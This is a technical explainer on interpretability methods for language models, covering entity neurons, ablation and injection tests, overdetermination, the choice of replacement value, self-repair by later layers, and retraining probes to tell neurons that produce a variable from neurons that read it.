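Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, used no probes. They looked for neurons that give a model access to what it knows about one person, place or work. They call these neurons *entity cells*, after the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to a single person. Their main model was Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba with 28 layers and about half a million MLP neurons. They selected 200 popular entities from PopQA, a set of factual questions drawn from Wikidata.

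To find a candidate for Barack Obama, they ran prompts such as "The origin of Barack Obama" and recorded every neuron at the last token of the name. They expressed each activation as $z$, the number of standard deviations from the neuron's average over 399 generic prompts, and scored each neuron by

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z}$$

across the prompts about Obama. The neuron with the highest score became the candidate. For 99% of the entities it was in one of the first six layers.

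The score is higher for neurons that respond more strongly and consistently. Yona and colleagues used two prompts per entity, which they acknowledge can make individual results unstable. For example, a neuron with $z$ values of 10 and 12 has a mean of 11 and a standard deviation of 1, so it scores 121. A neuron with values of 2.00 and 2.01 scores about 800, because its two weak responses are almost identical. The score also doesn't compare one entity with another, so the later tests have to establish selectivity.

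Yona and colleagues ablated each candidate neuron by multiplying its activation by a factor $\alpha$, which they lowered from 1 to −3. For the Obama neuron, a score for recall of facts about Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123 at $\alpha = -3$, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. By their criteria, ablating 131 of the 200 candidates substantially reduced recall specifically for the candidate's own entity, without destabilising the model. The other 69, including the candidates for China, Italy and Berlin, did not meet the criteria.

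This experiment supports necessity for behaviour, but less strongly than an ordinary ablation would. Multiplying the activation $a$ by −3 changes the stream by $-4a\,w_{\text{out}}$, four times as much as setting it to zero would. If a second neuron also adds $a\,w_{\text{out}}$, zeroing the first leaves half of the original signal, which may be enough for the model to answer. Multiplying the first by −3 leaves $-2a\,w_{\text{out}}$, which is the original signal reversed. A neuron with an exact duplicate could therefore appear necessary in this test when it isn't.

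**Injection.** The next experiment tested sufficiency for behaviour in the 131 candidates that had passed. Of 262 questions, two about each entity, Yona and colleagues kept the 109 for which the model's five most likely next tokens included the first token of a correct answer. They replaced the name with the letter X, as in "Who is the spouse of X?". At this placeholder they set the internal vector to an average over entities, then set one neuron to a value based on its activation when the name was present.

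| What they put at the placeholder | Correct answer in the top five |
|---|---|
| Average entity only | 1.8% |
| Average entity and a neuron for a different entity | 1.8% |
| Average entity and the matching neuron | 63.3% |

The controls show that neither the average vector nor just any entity neuron produces the answers. Using several neurons instead of one raised the number of entities that passed only from 41 to 42 of 79. However, Yona and colleagues tried nine strengths for each entity, up to 200 times the neuron's usual deviation from its average, and reported the best, which they note may make the results too optimistic. The experiment also leaves the rest of the model intact, so it shows only that one neuron can be enough to trigger recall. The facts themselves may depend on many other neurons.

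The variable may not always be the entity itself. In the list of candidates, Japan and the Empire of Japan share a neuron, as do Madrid and Atlético de Madrid, and Troy and Helen of Troy. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the method measures activations there, so these neurons may respond to the word. Injecting an unrelated entity's neuron wouldn't reveal this. A shared word can't explain the results for some other entities. The top neuron for Paris was the same across several languages and scripts, and "FBI" led to the same neuron as the agency's full name.

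The results held up well in the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, where 190 of the 200 entities had the same top neuron. They were much weaker in other model families:

| Model | Passed ablation (of 200) | Of these, passed injection |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

In OLMo, the model with the best injection results, ablation also reduced recall for the control entity.

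None of these experiments tests either claim about decoding. Early entity neurons may hint at where a model stores facts. But to show that the Obama neuron is a producer of identity, we would have to ablate it and train a new probe at a later layer to recognise Obama. The probe might well succeed, because the tokens of the name are still in the input.

### When either of two neurons would do

Tests of necessity miss causes in cases of what philosophers of causation call *overdetermination*. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, gives the example of two children who throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so neither was necessary, and a test of necessity would count neither as a cause.

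The same happens when a later neuron responds to A *or* B. It is the mirror image of a neuron that needs A *and* B:

| Response requires | Ablate A alone | Ablate A and B | Activate A alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | Lost | Lost | Not restored |
| A or B | Survives | Lost | Restored |

A is sufficient but not necessary in the "or" case, and necessary but not sufficient in the "and" case. Mueller therefore recommends both ablating active components and activating inactive ones. In the "or" case, we can find A by activation without knowing about B, but to show by ablation that the model depends on the two neurons, we have to remove them together.

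Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*, searched for such pairs. They call a set of neurons *degenerate knowledge neurons* if suppressing any part of the set barely lowers the probability of the correct fact, but suppressing the whole set lowers it substantially. They found such pairs in multilingual models and in BERT and GPT-2. Because $n$ neurons have $2^n$ subsets, they searched only pairs in which suppressing either neuron alone had proved harmless. *Cracking Factual Knowledge* (2024) extends the idea to larger sets.

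A search limited to pairs of neurons can miss large effects. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) identifies four neurons in each of two small Llama models and masks every combination of them. Removing one, two or three caused only mild harm. Removing all four raised perplexity, the exponential of the loss, by up to five or six orders of magnitude, which adds roughly 12 to 14 nats to the loss. Because this damages the whole model, these neurons would also count as necessary for answering questions about latitude, even if they had no specific role in representing latitude. A test on a set of neurons therefore needs unrelated tasks and random sets of the same size as controls.

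Large sets don't always contain substitutes, either. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* reports that removing one particular neuron from a group that copies text from earlier in the prompt raised the divergence from the model's original predictions from 0.05 to 7.37. The paper also tests all 64 subsets of a group of six neurons involved in using "an" before a vowel, and removing any one of the six left the predictions almost unchanged. Mueller noted in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated true overdetermination in a large language model, since overlapping contributions usually add up and each remains measurable. The six neurons come close to an example, but the experiment had already ablated most other MLP neurons in their layers, so it doesn't show how they overlap in the intact model.

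Sometimes the substitute becomes important only after the original is gone. GPT-2 small has three attention heads that copy a name to complete sentences such as "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", and eight known backups for them. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranks heads by the effect of ablating each one. This ranking separated the backups from other heads with an AUROC of only 0.60 in the intact model, but 0.94 when the three main heads had been removed first. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) questions whether such cases are self-repair, and traces the effect to heads that already counteract the main ones in the intact model.

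Testing every pair of neurons in Qwen2.5-7B would take about 140 billion ablations, so researchers have to start from a short list or remove neurons they have already found and search again. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected small groups and finds that different subsets can each be sufficient, so even an exhaustive search may not give a single answer. Zero ablation and resampling also disagreed completely about the same neurons, so anyone claiming that a set of neurons is necessary has to specify the replacement value as well as the set.

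Substitutes affect decoding in the same way. If two neurons write the same latitude signal, a new probe may score just as well after we ablate either one alone. By the counterfactual definition, neither neuron is then a producer on its own, but the pair is.

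## Scoring an ablation by the rise in loss

Whether a neuron writes latitude or reads it became a practical question when Gurnee and Tegmark found single neurons in Llama-2 that raised it. They measured the importance of these neurons by how much next-token loss rose after ablation, which tests whether a neuron is necessary for the model's behaviour.

### Six datasets and a search for neurons

Besides places worldwide, Gurnee and Tegmark collected two more sets of places and three sets of names or titles with dates. They trained linear probes on every layer for each set. These are the held-out $R^2$ scores at 60% of the way through the smallest and largest Llama-2 models:

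| Dataset | Entries | Llama-2-7b | Llama-2-70b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Historical figures, by year of death | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Songs, films and books, by release date | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| *New York Times* headlines, by date | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

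Gurnee and Tegmark split the songs, films and books by creator, so a probe couldn't date a song by recognising an artist from its training set. Pythia models scored much lower than Llama-2. They suspect this is because Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens and Llama-2 on 2 trillion.

Asking for the latitude and longitude before giving the name barely changed the score, although putting ten random tokens before the name lowered it. The models therefore seem to compute a location whether or not they are asked for one. This matters for ablations because the loss can reflect a neuron's contribution to latitude only on tokens where the model uses latitude.

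Gurnee and Tegmark looked for evidence that the model uses the probe's direction by searching for neurons whose input *or* output weights resemble it. This search can find both neurons that read from the direction and neurons that write to it. They then projected the saved residual stream activations onto the weights of the best-matching neurons. The projections followed the true coordinates or dates for every type of entity in the datasets.

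Projecting the residual stream onto a neuron's weights does not give the neuron's own activation. With input weights, the projection gives at most one of the two factors that a gated neuron multiplies. With output weights, it measures what the stream contains along the direction the neuron writes to, which may have come from other blocks. Gurnee and Tegmark call the existence of these neurons very strong evidence that the model makes use of space and time. That is reasonable for neurons with matching input weights, because they read the direction. If only a neuron's output weights match, the neuron shows that the model writes along the direction, but some other component would have to read it for the model to use it.

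### Pinning one neuron and zeroing four

After the search, Gurnee and Tegmark ran two experiments on Llama-2-7b. The first used neuron 3610 of layer 19 (L19.3610), which has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They gave the model the title and creator of a famous work followed by "was written in 19", so that the next token would supply the decade. They then pinned the neuron's activation to the same value at every token and repeated this over a range of values. Changing the pinned value could change the predicted decade for a song, a film and a book. For comparison, they also pinned nine other neurons in the layer.

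This tests sufficiency for behaviour. A neuron that writes a date for later layers to use could pass, and so could one that reads a date and promotes the matching digit.

In the second experiment, they ran the model on Wikipedia articles about places and about recent art and entertainment. They set two "space neurons" and two "time neurons" to zero, one at a time, and recorded the rise in loss on each token. For each neuron, they listed the ten contexts in which the loss rose most.

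| Neuron | Largest rise (nats) | Where it occurred | The other nine contexts |
|---|---|---|---|
| L20.7573 (space) | 2.107 | The Köppen code for the climate of Bom Jesus | Six Köppen codes, two temperatures, one month |
| L20.7423 (space) | 1.971 | "Europe", after a description of Mount Etna | "Europe" four times, "Western", "Southern", two digits of years, the first letter of a name |
| L18.9387 (time) | 2.254 | The start of an album title | Eight titles, one personal name |
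| L19.3610 (time) | 1.082 | The exclamation mark in the album title *Louder!* | Six titles, two digits of years, one personal name |

A rise in loss of 1.971 nats divides the probability of the correct token by $e^{1.971} \approx 7.2$. If the intact model gave "Europe" a probability of 0.80, the ablated model would give it 0.11.

L20.7423 resembles the imaginary Europe neuron, which reads latitude and promotes "Europe". L20.7573 is harder to interpret. The seven codes in its list are all "Aw" or "Am", the Köppen climate codes for tropical savanna and tropical monsoon. In six of the seven cases, the preceding text contains the word "tropical", and in several it names the exact climate type. The model could predict the code from those words without using the place's location. The neuron may read latitude as further evidence for the code, or it may respond to climate and track latitude only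 because the two are correlated.

The lists for the time neurons are also indirect evidence about time. The model has to predict part of a year in only two of the twenty contexts. A release date could help the model choose among an artist's albums, but these contexts don't show that the neuron supplied a date.

All four neurons are in layers 18 to 20 of 32, after the probe curve has largely levelled off. They come too late to have produced the information that a probe finds halfway through the model. They could still produce latitude or dates for later layers, but Gurnee and Tegmark trained no new probes after the ablations, so we can't tell from their results whether these neurons do.

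The tables also omit the average rise, the tokens on which the loss fell and the effect of zeroing random neurons, so the lists of the ten largest rises are hard to interpret. If removing a neuron raised the loss by 2 nats on ten tokens out of a million and had no effect on the others, the average rise would be 0.00002 nats, but the neuron's list would look as impressive as that of a neuron that matters for every mention of Europe. For any neuron, the ten largest rises also become more extreme as the amount of text grows.

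### Why loss can't separate the two roles

For a token that has probability $p$ in the intact model and $p^{-n}$ after the ablation of neuron $n$, the rise in loss is

$$\Delta_n = \ln p - \ln p^{-n}$$

A rise in loss shows that the prediction in this context depended on the neuron, given the replacement value, but not what the neuron contributed. Ablating either the name neuron or the Europe neuron makes "Europe" less likely, and in a toy network with one producer and one reader, both ablations raise the loss by the same amount.

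The variety of affected tokens may help distinguish producers from consumers. A producer of latitude can have several readers, so ablating it may harm predictions about climate, continents and time zones. Ablating a neuron that only promotes "Europe" should harm a narrower set of predictions. But ablating a producer with a single reader looks like ablating that reader, and one consumer can promote many different tokens.

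Comparing a component's *total effect* with its *direct effect* can also help tell producers from consumers. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) defines the total effect as the change in the output when everything after the ablated component responds as usual. The rise in loss is one way to measure it. The direct effect is the change when all other components keep the outputs they had in the intact model. The Europe neuron has a large direct effect because it writes straight to the logit for "Europe", while the name neuron's direct effect may be close to zero because it works through the Europe neuron.

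A large direct effect is evidence that a neuron acts on the output itself, but both producers and consumers can have a small one. For example, a consumer neuron that reads latitude only to mark the place as European for a later layer has a small direct effect.

Measuring the rise in loss can also miss a producer completely. If a neuron writes latitude but nothing later in the text depends on latitude, ablating the neuron doesn't raise the loss, however much a new probe's score would fall.

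### Harm from the replacement value

The rise in loss is an imprecise measure of how much the model needed the information a neuron carried, because part of the rise comes from the replacement value. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* separates these two sources of harm. Any constant removes the information, but a constant far from the neuron's usual activation also pushes the residual stream into states that are rare or absent in normal operation. The paper proposes *peak ablation*, which divides a neuron's activations into narrow bins and uses the midpoint of the fullest bin as the replacement value.

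To compare the methods, the paper ablated random halves of the neurons in the attention blocks of several models. In the two models that predict the next token, the average loss was:

| Replacement value | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 2.24 | 1.89 |
| Most common value (peak) | 2.93 | 2.35 |
| Mean | 3.09 | 2.43 |
| Zero | 3.19 | 2.49 |
| Values from random or generated input | 4.26–4.89 | 4.52–5.88 |

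Replacing an activation with the peak, the mean or zero removes the same information, because all three are constants, so any difference in loss comes from the value chosen. In Mistral, zero ablation raised the loss by 0.60 and peak ablation by 0.46, so about a quarter of the rise under zero ablation can be attributed to using zero. The experiment used only three random selections of neurons, and in OPT the spread between selections was nearly as large as the difference between zero and peak. It also ablated attention neurons in bulk, and most of these have activations centred on zero. A single MLP neuron whose usual activation is not zero could be much more sensitive to zeroing.

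No constant is best for every model. In the paper's image model, the three constants gave almost the same loss. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) found that setting neurons to zero did significantly less damage than setting them to their mean in convolutional networks trained to classify small images.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* gives a more principled answer, which is to use the constant $a^*$ that keeps the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the intact model's. The resulting loss is a lower bound for every replacement that doesn't depend on the input, because a random replacement's average loss is an average over constants, none of which does better than $a^*$. The paper calls any loss above this bound *spoofing*, because the replacement has inserted misleading information as well as deleting the original.

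In tests on GPT-2 small, using sentences that require the model to repeat the right name, spoofing accounted for most of the loss from zero and mean ablation of attention heads and whole MLP blocks. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation and 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation. The replacement value also affected which components seemed important. The paper compared each method's ranking of components with the ranking produced by using replacement values from the same sentence with different names. The rank correlation was 0.907 for optimal ablation, 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation. These components are much larger than single neurons, so the percentages may not apply to neurons, but zero is a poor default for ranking.

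Zeroing a neuron has a further problem when the neuron encodes a continuous variable. The imaginary name neuron's activation is latitude divided by ten, so it is normally zero for a place on the equator. Zeroing it in a sentence about Oslo replaces 60° north with 0° rather than removing the latitude information.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* puts all such replacements on a common scale. It takes two prompts that differ in the variable of interest, on which the neuron has activations $a$ and $a'$, and defines the dose of a replacement value $v$ as

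$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

The original activation has a dose of 1, the other prompt's activation has a dose of −1, and the midpoint, which favours neither prompt, has a dose of 0. For Oslo (activation 6.0) paired with Rome (4.2), setting the name neuron to zero is a dose of $2 \times 5.1/(-1.8) \approx -5.7$. For Rome paired with Madrid (4.0), it is a dose of −41. Swapping the two places is only a dose of −1, so the ablation goes well beyond a swap in both pairs, and much further in the second. Averaging the loss over prompts therefore combines interventions of very different sizes.

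### Neurons that change confidence

Some neurons affect the loss without favouring any particular token. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues) describes such neurons, called *entropy neurons*, in the last layer of several models, including Llama-2-7B. They have unusually large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits, because they write along directions that the final matrix maps to almost zero. In GPT-2 small, these directions span about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions.

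Entropy neurons act through layer normalisation, which divides the final residual stream by a measure of its size. If an entropy neuron adds a large vector to the stream, the division shrinks everything else in it, and the logits move closer together. The ranking of the tokens barely changes, but the model becomes less confident.

Suppose there are only three possible tokens, and their logits would be 3, 0 and 0 without the neuron. The neuron scales them by 0.8, to 2.4, 0 and 0. Ablating it lowers the loss from 0.17 to 0.09 nats if the first token is correct, and raises it from 2.57 to 3.09 if one of the others is correct. The neuron therefore appears important wherever the model is confidently wrong, although it carries no information about which token should come next.

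Stolfo and colleagues observed this pattern in one of GPT-2 small's entropy neurons. In a text about "Skin Peeling and Mesotherapy", the model confidently predicted the wrong continuation after "Mes", and the neuron reduced the resulting loss. They also identified *token frequency neurons*, which move the model's predictions towards or away from overall token frequencies. The rise in loss from ablating one of these neurons could depend on how common the next token is.

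To test whether entropy neurons act through normalisation, Stolfo and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its mean and measured the change in loss twice, once normally and once with the final normalisation's scale frozen at its original value. The two measurements did not differ significantly for 100 random neurons, but they differed substantially for six entropy neurons in GPT-2 small. In some cases, freezing the scale removed most of the effect.

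The four neurons that Gurnee and Tegmark ablated are well before the last layer, so they aren't among those this study examined. But the study shows why a context list needs controls. If a confidence neuron happened to be more active in texts about northern places, its activation would correlate with latitude, and ablating it would raise the loss in some of those texts.

### Compensation by later layers

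The two confounds above can make a neuron seem more important than it is, but changes in later layers often make it seem less important. McGrath and colleagues ablated one layer at a time in a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model by replacing the layer's output with outputs from other prompts. Their 1,209 prompts asked for facts, such as the sport a person plays. After they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more to the model's original answer. Some later MLP blocks that had been suppressing that answer suppressed it less.

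In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70% of the logit that the ablation had removed. The loss then rises far less than the layer's contribution in the intact model would suggest. McGrath and colleagues conclude that a component may be important even if ablating it has a weak effect.

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) tested single attention heads on ordinary text. It measured *self-repair* as the difference between the actual change in the correct token's logit and the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributed 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model made up 0.3. Many heads in the later layers of several models showed some repair on average, but the amount varied widely between tokens. For some tokens, the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so ablating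 the head raised the correct token's logit.

Normalisation causes some of this repair, without any response from later heads or neurons. Removing a head usually makes the final stream smaller, so normalisation divides by a smaller number and all the remaining logits grow. If the correct token's logit is 10 and the stream shrinks by about 2%, the rescaling adds roughly 0.2, which offsets about 40% of a lost contribution of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but they describe this figure as a rough indication. Zero ablation can change the size of the stream most, so they suggest avoiding it or freezing the normalisation.

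A single neuron can also compensate for part of an ablation. In Llama-7B, Rushing and Nanda ablated an attention head in layer 30 and looked at the tokens where its direct effect was largest. In more than 40% of cases, one neuron in the final layer made up for at least 10% of the lost effect. Such neurons had often been reducing the head's effect and stopped doing so when the head was ablated.

A more recent paper, *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, suggests that this opposition is a normal part of the intact model. It examined four models that judged factual statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the effect on the answer. The paper gradually weakened the signal from these neurons and measured how 81 later units responded. The contributions of 68 units changed roughly linearly with the dose, and 52 of those opposed the main neurons. If a unit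 were a backup that switches on only after damage, its contribution should instead stay flat and then jump. The linear pattern held only for doses between −1 and 1, and the study covers one task with a one-word answer.

Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response there, compared with the 30% that Rushing and Nanda report. But the two experiments measure different things, and replacing one normal signal with its opposite doesn't necessarily shrink the residual stream the way removing a head does.

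Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found opposition between adjacent layers without ablating anything. They compared the vectors that layers add to the residual stream, averaging over about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Mistral, the vectors of adjacent layers had an average cosine of about −0.2. If both vectors are equally long, the second cancels a fifth of the first. Layers further apart showed no such opposition on average. Using interventions, the researchers confirmed that a layer adjusts its correction to the strength of the previous layer's output.

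In Llama 3.1 8B, this correction was especially frequent on numbers, dates and punctuation. Removing a neuron that writes a date could therefore also remove part of the next layer's correction, making the neuron's contribution look smaller than it was. This is a guess, because Patrawala and colleagues studied whole layers and did not examine Llama-2.

Compensation may also bias comparisons between producers and consumers. A neuron in layer 10 has many later blocks that can compensate for its removal, whereas a neuron in the last MLP block has only the final normalisation after it. Ablating the later neuron may therefore raise the loss more even if the model relied more on the earlier one.

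### A better loss experiment

A better experiment would start from the average change in loss over a large sample of text. The signed average shows whether the model does better or worse without the neuron, but helpful and harmful effects can cancel, so Stolfo and colleagues averaged the *absolute* change over 25,600 tokens. It makes sense to report both averages, and to keep lists of extreme contexts as a source of hypotheses. If the worst contexts in one half of the articles suggest that a neuron matters for "Europe", the other half can provide an unbiased estimate of the rise in loss on that word.

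Researchers should also run the same ablation on random neurons from the same layer. These controls should change the residual stream about as much as the candidate does when ablated, because ablating an almost inactive neuron rarely raises the loss. Researchers can match neurons by the average length of this change, $(\tilde{a} - a)\,w_{\text{out}}$. A candidate that is no different from 100 matched neurons has about a 1% chance of raising the loss more than all of them. This figure applies only if the candidate was chosen in advance, not picked as the best of many.

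The most informative comparison is between tokens that need the variable and tokens that don't. Let $T_+$ be a set of tokens whose prediction depends on latitude and $T_-$ a set whose prediction doesn't. The specific effect of neuron $n$ is

$$s_n = \bar{\Delta}_n(T_+) - \bar{\Delta}_n(T_-)$$

where $\bar{\Delta}_n$ is the average rise in loss over the set. A neuron that costs 0.060 nats on the first set and 0.010 on the second has a specific effect of 0.050. One that costs 0.060 and 0.058 does general harm and scores only 0.002. The random neurons should be scored in the same way. Both sets should have similar losses in the intact model, since a confidence neuron affects confident and uncertain predictions differently.

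Repeating the experiment with another replacement value and with the normalisation frozen would show how much of the effect depends on those choices. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, for example, reran its main zero-ablation experiments using the mean as the replacement value.

It can be hard to tell whether a token belongs in $T_+$ or $T_-$. The code "Aw" after "tropical savanna climate" belongs in $T_-$, because the text already gives the answer. "Europe" after a sentence about Mount Etna may not belong in $T_+$, because the model may recall Etna's continent without using its latitude. $T_+$ would be better with tokens that depend closely on latitude, such as the month in which summer begins, and $T_-$ with other facts about the same places, such as their languages or currencies. Ablating a neuron that only helps the model recognise the place should then raise the loss on both sets.

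## Ablating neurons and retraining the probe

The rise in loss can't distinguish a producer from its only reader, but based on the definition of a producer, training a new probe after the ablation might.

### The protocol

For latitude, the experiment has seven steps.

1. Split the places into three sets: one for choosing neurons, one for training probes and one for testing them.
2. On the first set, record the activations of the MLP neurons in layer $\ell$ and rank the neurons by the size of their correlation with latitude.
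3. Train a probe on the intact model's stream after a later layer $m$, using the second set, and measure its $R^2$ on the third. This is the *frozen probe*.
4. Set the top $k$ neurons to their mean activation over place names, run the model on the second and third sets again and save the stream after layer $m$.
5. Apply the frozen probe unchanged to the third set. This gives the *frozen score*.
6. Train a new probe on the ablated activations of the second set and test it on the third. This gives the *retrained score*.
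7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 with random sets of $k$ neurons from the same layer, then with other values of $k$, $\ell$ and $m$.

Ranking the neurons on a separate set of places guards against chance matches. With 100 places, the correlation between latitude and an unrelated neuron is typically about 0.1 away from zero, so the strongest correlation among 10,000 unrelated neurons would be roughly 0.4. With 5,000 places, it would be only about 0.06.

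The ablation should cover every token of the name, even though the probe uses only the last one. Barenholtz reports in *World Properties without World Models* (2026) that Pythia's tokenizer splits 97% of the names in Gurnee and Tegmark's data into several tokens, with a median of three. A neuron could write latitude at the first token and an attention block could then carry it to the last, so ablating the neuron only at the last token would miss its contribution.

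The saved vectors also have to be the residual stream. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, points out that in GPT-NeoX models, which include Pythia, the last hidden state returned by the standard software option has already passed through the final normalisation. The last point on a probe curve built from these vectors therefore measures a different quantity from the other points. Jiang also found that probes on a bracket-counting task reached an accuracy of exactly 1.000 at two to four consecutive layers, so the layer counted as best changed with the random seed. Reporting results for every layer avoids this problem.

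The random neurons should change the stream about as much as the chosen ones when ablated, as in the loss experiment. *Predictive remapping and allocentric coding as consequences of energy efficiency* shows why. In its recurrent vision network of 4,096 units, zeroing 22 units chosen for their large weights in a position decoder raised the loss significantly, while zeroing 22 random units made no notable difference. But the chosen units were also significantly more active than average, so part of the contrast may come from how much activity each ablation removed.

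It is also useful to compare ablating the highest-ranked neurons with ablating the lowest-ranked ones. If ablating the lowest-ranked neurons works better, the ranking is a poor guide to what the model uses. Antverg and Belinkov got this result for some grammatical attributes when they zeroed coordinates from each end of a ranking.

### Frozen and retrained scores

A drop in the frozen probe's score shows that the ablation disturbed that probe's readout, while a drop in the retrained probe's score shows that the variable has become harder to decode for every probe of the chosen class. Apart from estimation error, the retrained probe can't score lower than the frozen one, because retraining could always return the old weights.

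If the frozen and retrained probes' scores fall by the same amount, the neurons supplied information that no new probe can recover. If only the frozen probe's score falls, the variable is still there, but in a form that the old weights no longer fit. This can happen when the neurons wrote a copy of the variable, or when they wrote something unrelated that the old probe had been using to cancel interference.

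Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, state this limit explicitly for a frozen decoder. They showed image networks 18,000 pictures of black and white dots and trained linear decoders for two quantities, the number of dots (1 to 30) and the proportion of white ones. They then removed the directions that encode one quantity and measured how much worse the decoder for the other became. The damage to the decoder for quantity $q$ was

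$$\Delta \mathrm{MAE}_q = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{i \in T}\left(|\hat{y}_q(x_i^{\text{abl}}) - y_{qi}| - |\hat{y}_q(x_i) - y_{qi}|\right)$$

where $T$ is the test set, $y_{qi}$ the true class of image $i$ and $\hat{y}_q$ the class that the decoder predicts from the intact activations $x_i$ or the ablated ones $x_i^{\text{abl}}$. In AlexNet, an early image classifier, removing the directions for proportion raised the average error in the number of dots from 1.27 to 3.24. Because the decoder stayed fixed, Cho and colleagues say, this measures how much that readout relied on the removed directions. It doesn't measure whether a refitted decoder could recover the number.

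In a second experiment in the same paper, Cho and colleagues deformed the activations of 12 trained vision networks to change the angle between the directions for number and those for proportion. Linear decoders retrained on the deformed activations did about equally well at every angle, but damage to a fixed decoder fell as the angle grew. The experiment manipulated directions in vision networks, not neurons in a language model, but the distinction between retrained and fixed decoders applies to both.

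Two of their precautions also apply to neurons. They excluded networks whose decoder was no better than always guessing the median class, since such a decoder has no information to lose. They also replaced the removed component with its mean, so that the activations as a whole did not shift relative to the fixed decoder.

*Latent computing by biological neural networks* (2025) describes a recurrent network of 100 neurons that has to remember two bits. Some neurons, which the paper calls *coding* neurons, hold this memory, and others, called *redundant* neurons, receive input from them. An observer can read the bits from either group. Perturbing the coding neurons changed the network's state, and the change was readable from both groups. Perturbing the redundant neurons made the readout from them wrong but left the network's state unchanged.

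### One producer and one consumer

A network with two neurons is enough to calculate all the scores exactly. Let $z$ be the variable, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A producer P writes

$$a = z + \varepsilon$$

into the first coordinate of the stream, where the noise $\varepsilon$ is independent of $z$ and has a variance of 0.25. A consumer C copies $a$ into the second coordinate, and the output predicts $z$ as 0.8 times that coordinate. Both neurons have the activation $a$, so both have a correlation of $1/\sqrt{1.25} \approx 0.89$ with $z$, and ranking by correlation can't tell them apart.

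The best linear prediction of $z$ from $a$ is $0.8a$, with an $R^2$ of $1/1.25 = 0.8$. On the stream $(a, a)$, any two weights that sum to 0.8 give this prediction. The pair with the smallest norm is $(0.4, 0.4)$, which ridge regression approaches as its penalty goes to zero.

Ablating C, with its mean of 0 as the replacement value, leaves the stream $(a, 0)$. The frozen probe now predicts $0.4a$, and its squared error is

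$$\mathbb{E}\left[(z - 0.4a)^2\right] = 1 - 0.8 + 0.16 \times 1.25 = 0.4$$

so its score is 0.6. A new probe gives the first coordinate a weight of 0.8 and scores 0.8 again. Ablating P instead leaves C with nothing to copy. Both coordinates are then 0, and so are both scores.

| Ablated neuron | Frozen score | Retrained score | Squared-error loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| C (consumer) | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
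| P (producer) | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The loss is the same for both ablations because either one sets the second coordinate to 0, which makes the prediction 0 for every input. Only the retrained probe's score clearly distinguishes the two neurons, since it falls to zero when the producer is ablated but doesn't change when the consumer is.

The frozen score for C depends partly on how the training method divided the probe's weight between two copies. If the original probe had the weights $(0.8, 0)$, its score would stay at 0.8 after the ablation. If it had the weights $(0, 0.8)$, its score would fall to 0, exactly as if C were the producer. All these probes are equally good on the intact model, and the retrained score is 0.8 in every case.

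The replacement value also matters much more for the frozen probe. Suppose the producer's activation has a mean of 5, so that $a = 5 + z + \varepsilon$, and the probe has an intercept of −4 to compensate. If we zero C, the frozen probe's predictions are on average 2 too low and its $R^2$ falls to −3.4. If we set C to its mean, its $R^2$ is 0.6, as before. A new probe learns a new intercept and has an $R^2$ of 0.8 either way.

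Retraining has to include choosing the ridge penalty again. The intact probe's weights $(0.4, 0.4)$ have a squared norm of 0.32, but the new probe needs $(0.8, 0)$, which has a squared norm of 0.64. A penalty strength chosen for the intact model would shrink the new weights more, so the retrained score could drop a little even though the consumer had added no information.

### Duplicate producers

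The clean result in the toy network depends on having only one producer. Suppose instead that two producers, P1 and P2, write identical copies of $a$, including the noise, into separate coordinates. C writes their average into a third coordinate, and the output again predicts $z$ as 0.8 times C's coordinate.

If we ablate P1, the stream becomes $(0, a, a/2)$. A new probe can still recover $a$ and scores 0.8. The output is now $0.4a$, so the loss rises from 0.2 to 0.4.

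| Ablated neurons | Frozen score | Retrained score | Squared-error loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| P1 or P2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.71 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| P1 and P2 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |

The probe scores for P1 alone, 0.6 and 0.8, are the same as those for the consumer in the first network, and the loss rises in both cases. Anyone who ablated one neuron at a time would conclude that this network has three consumers and no producer.

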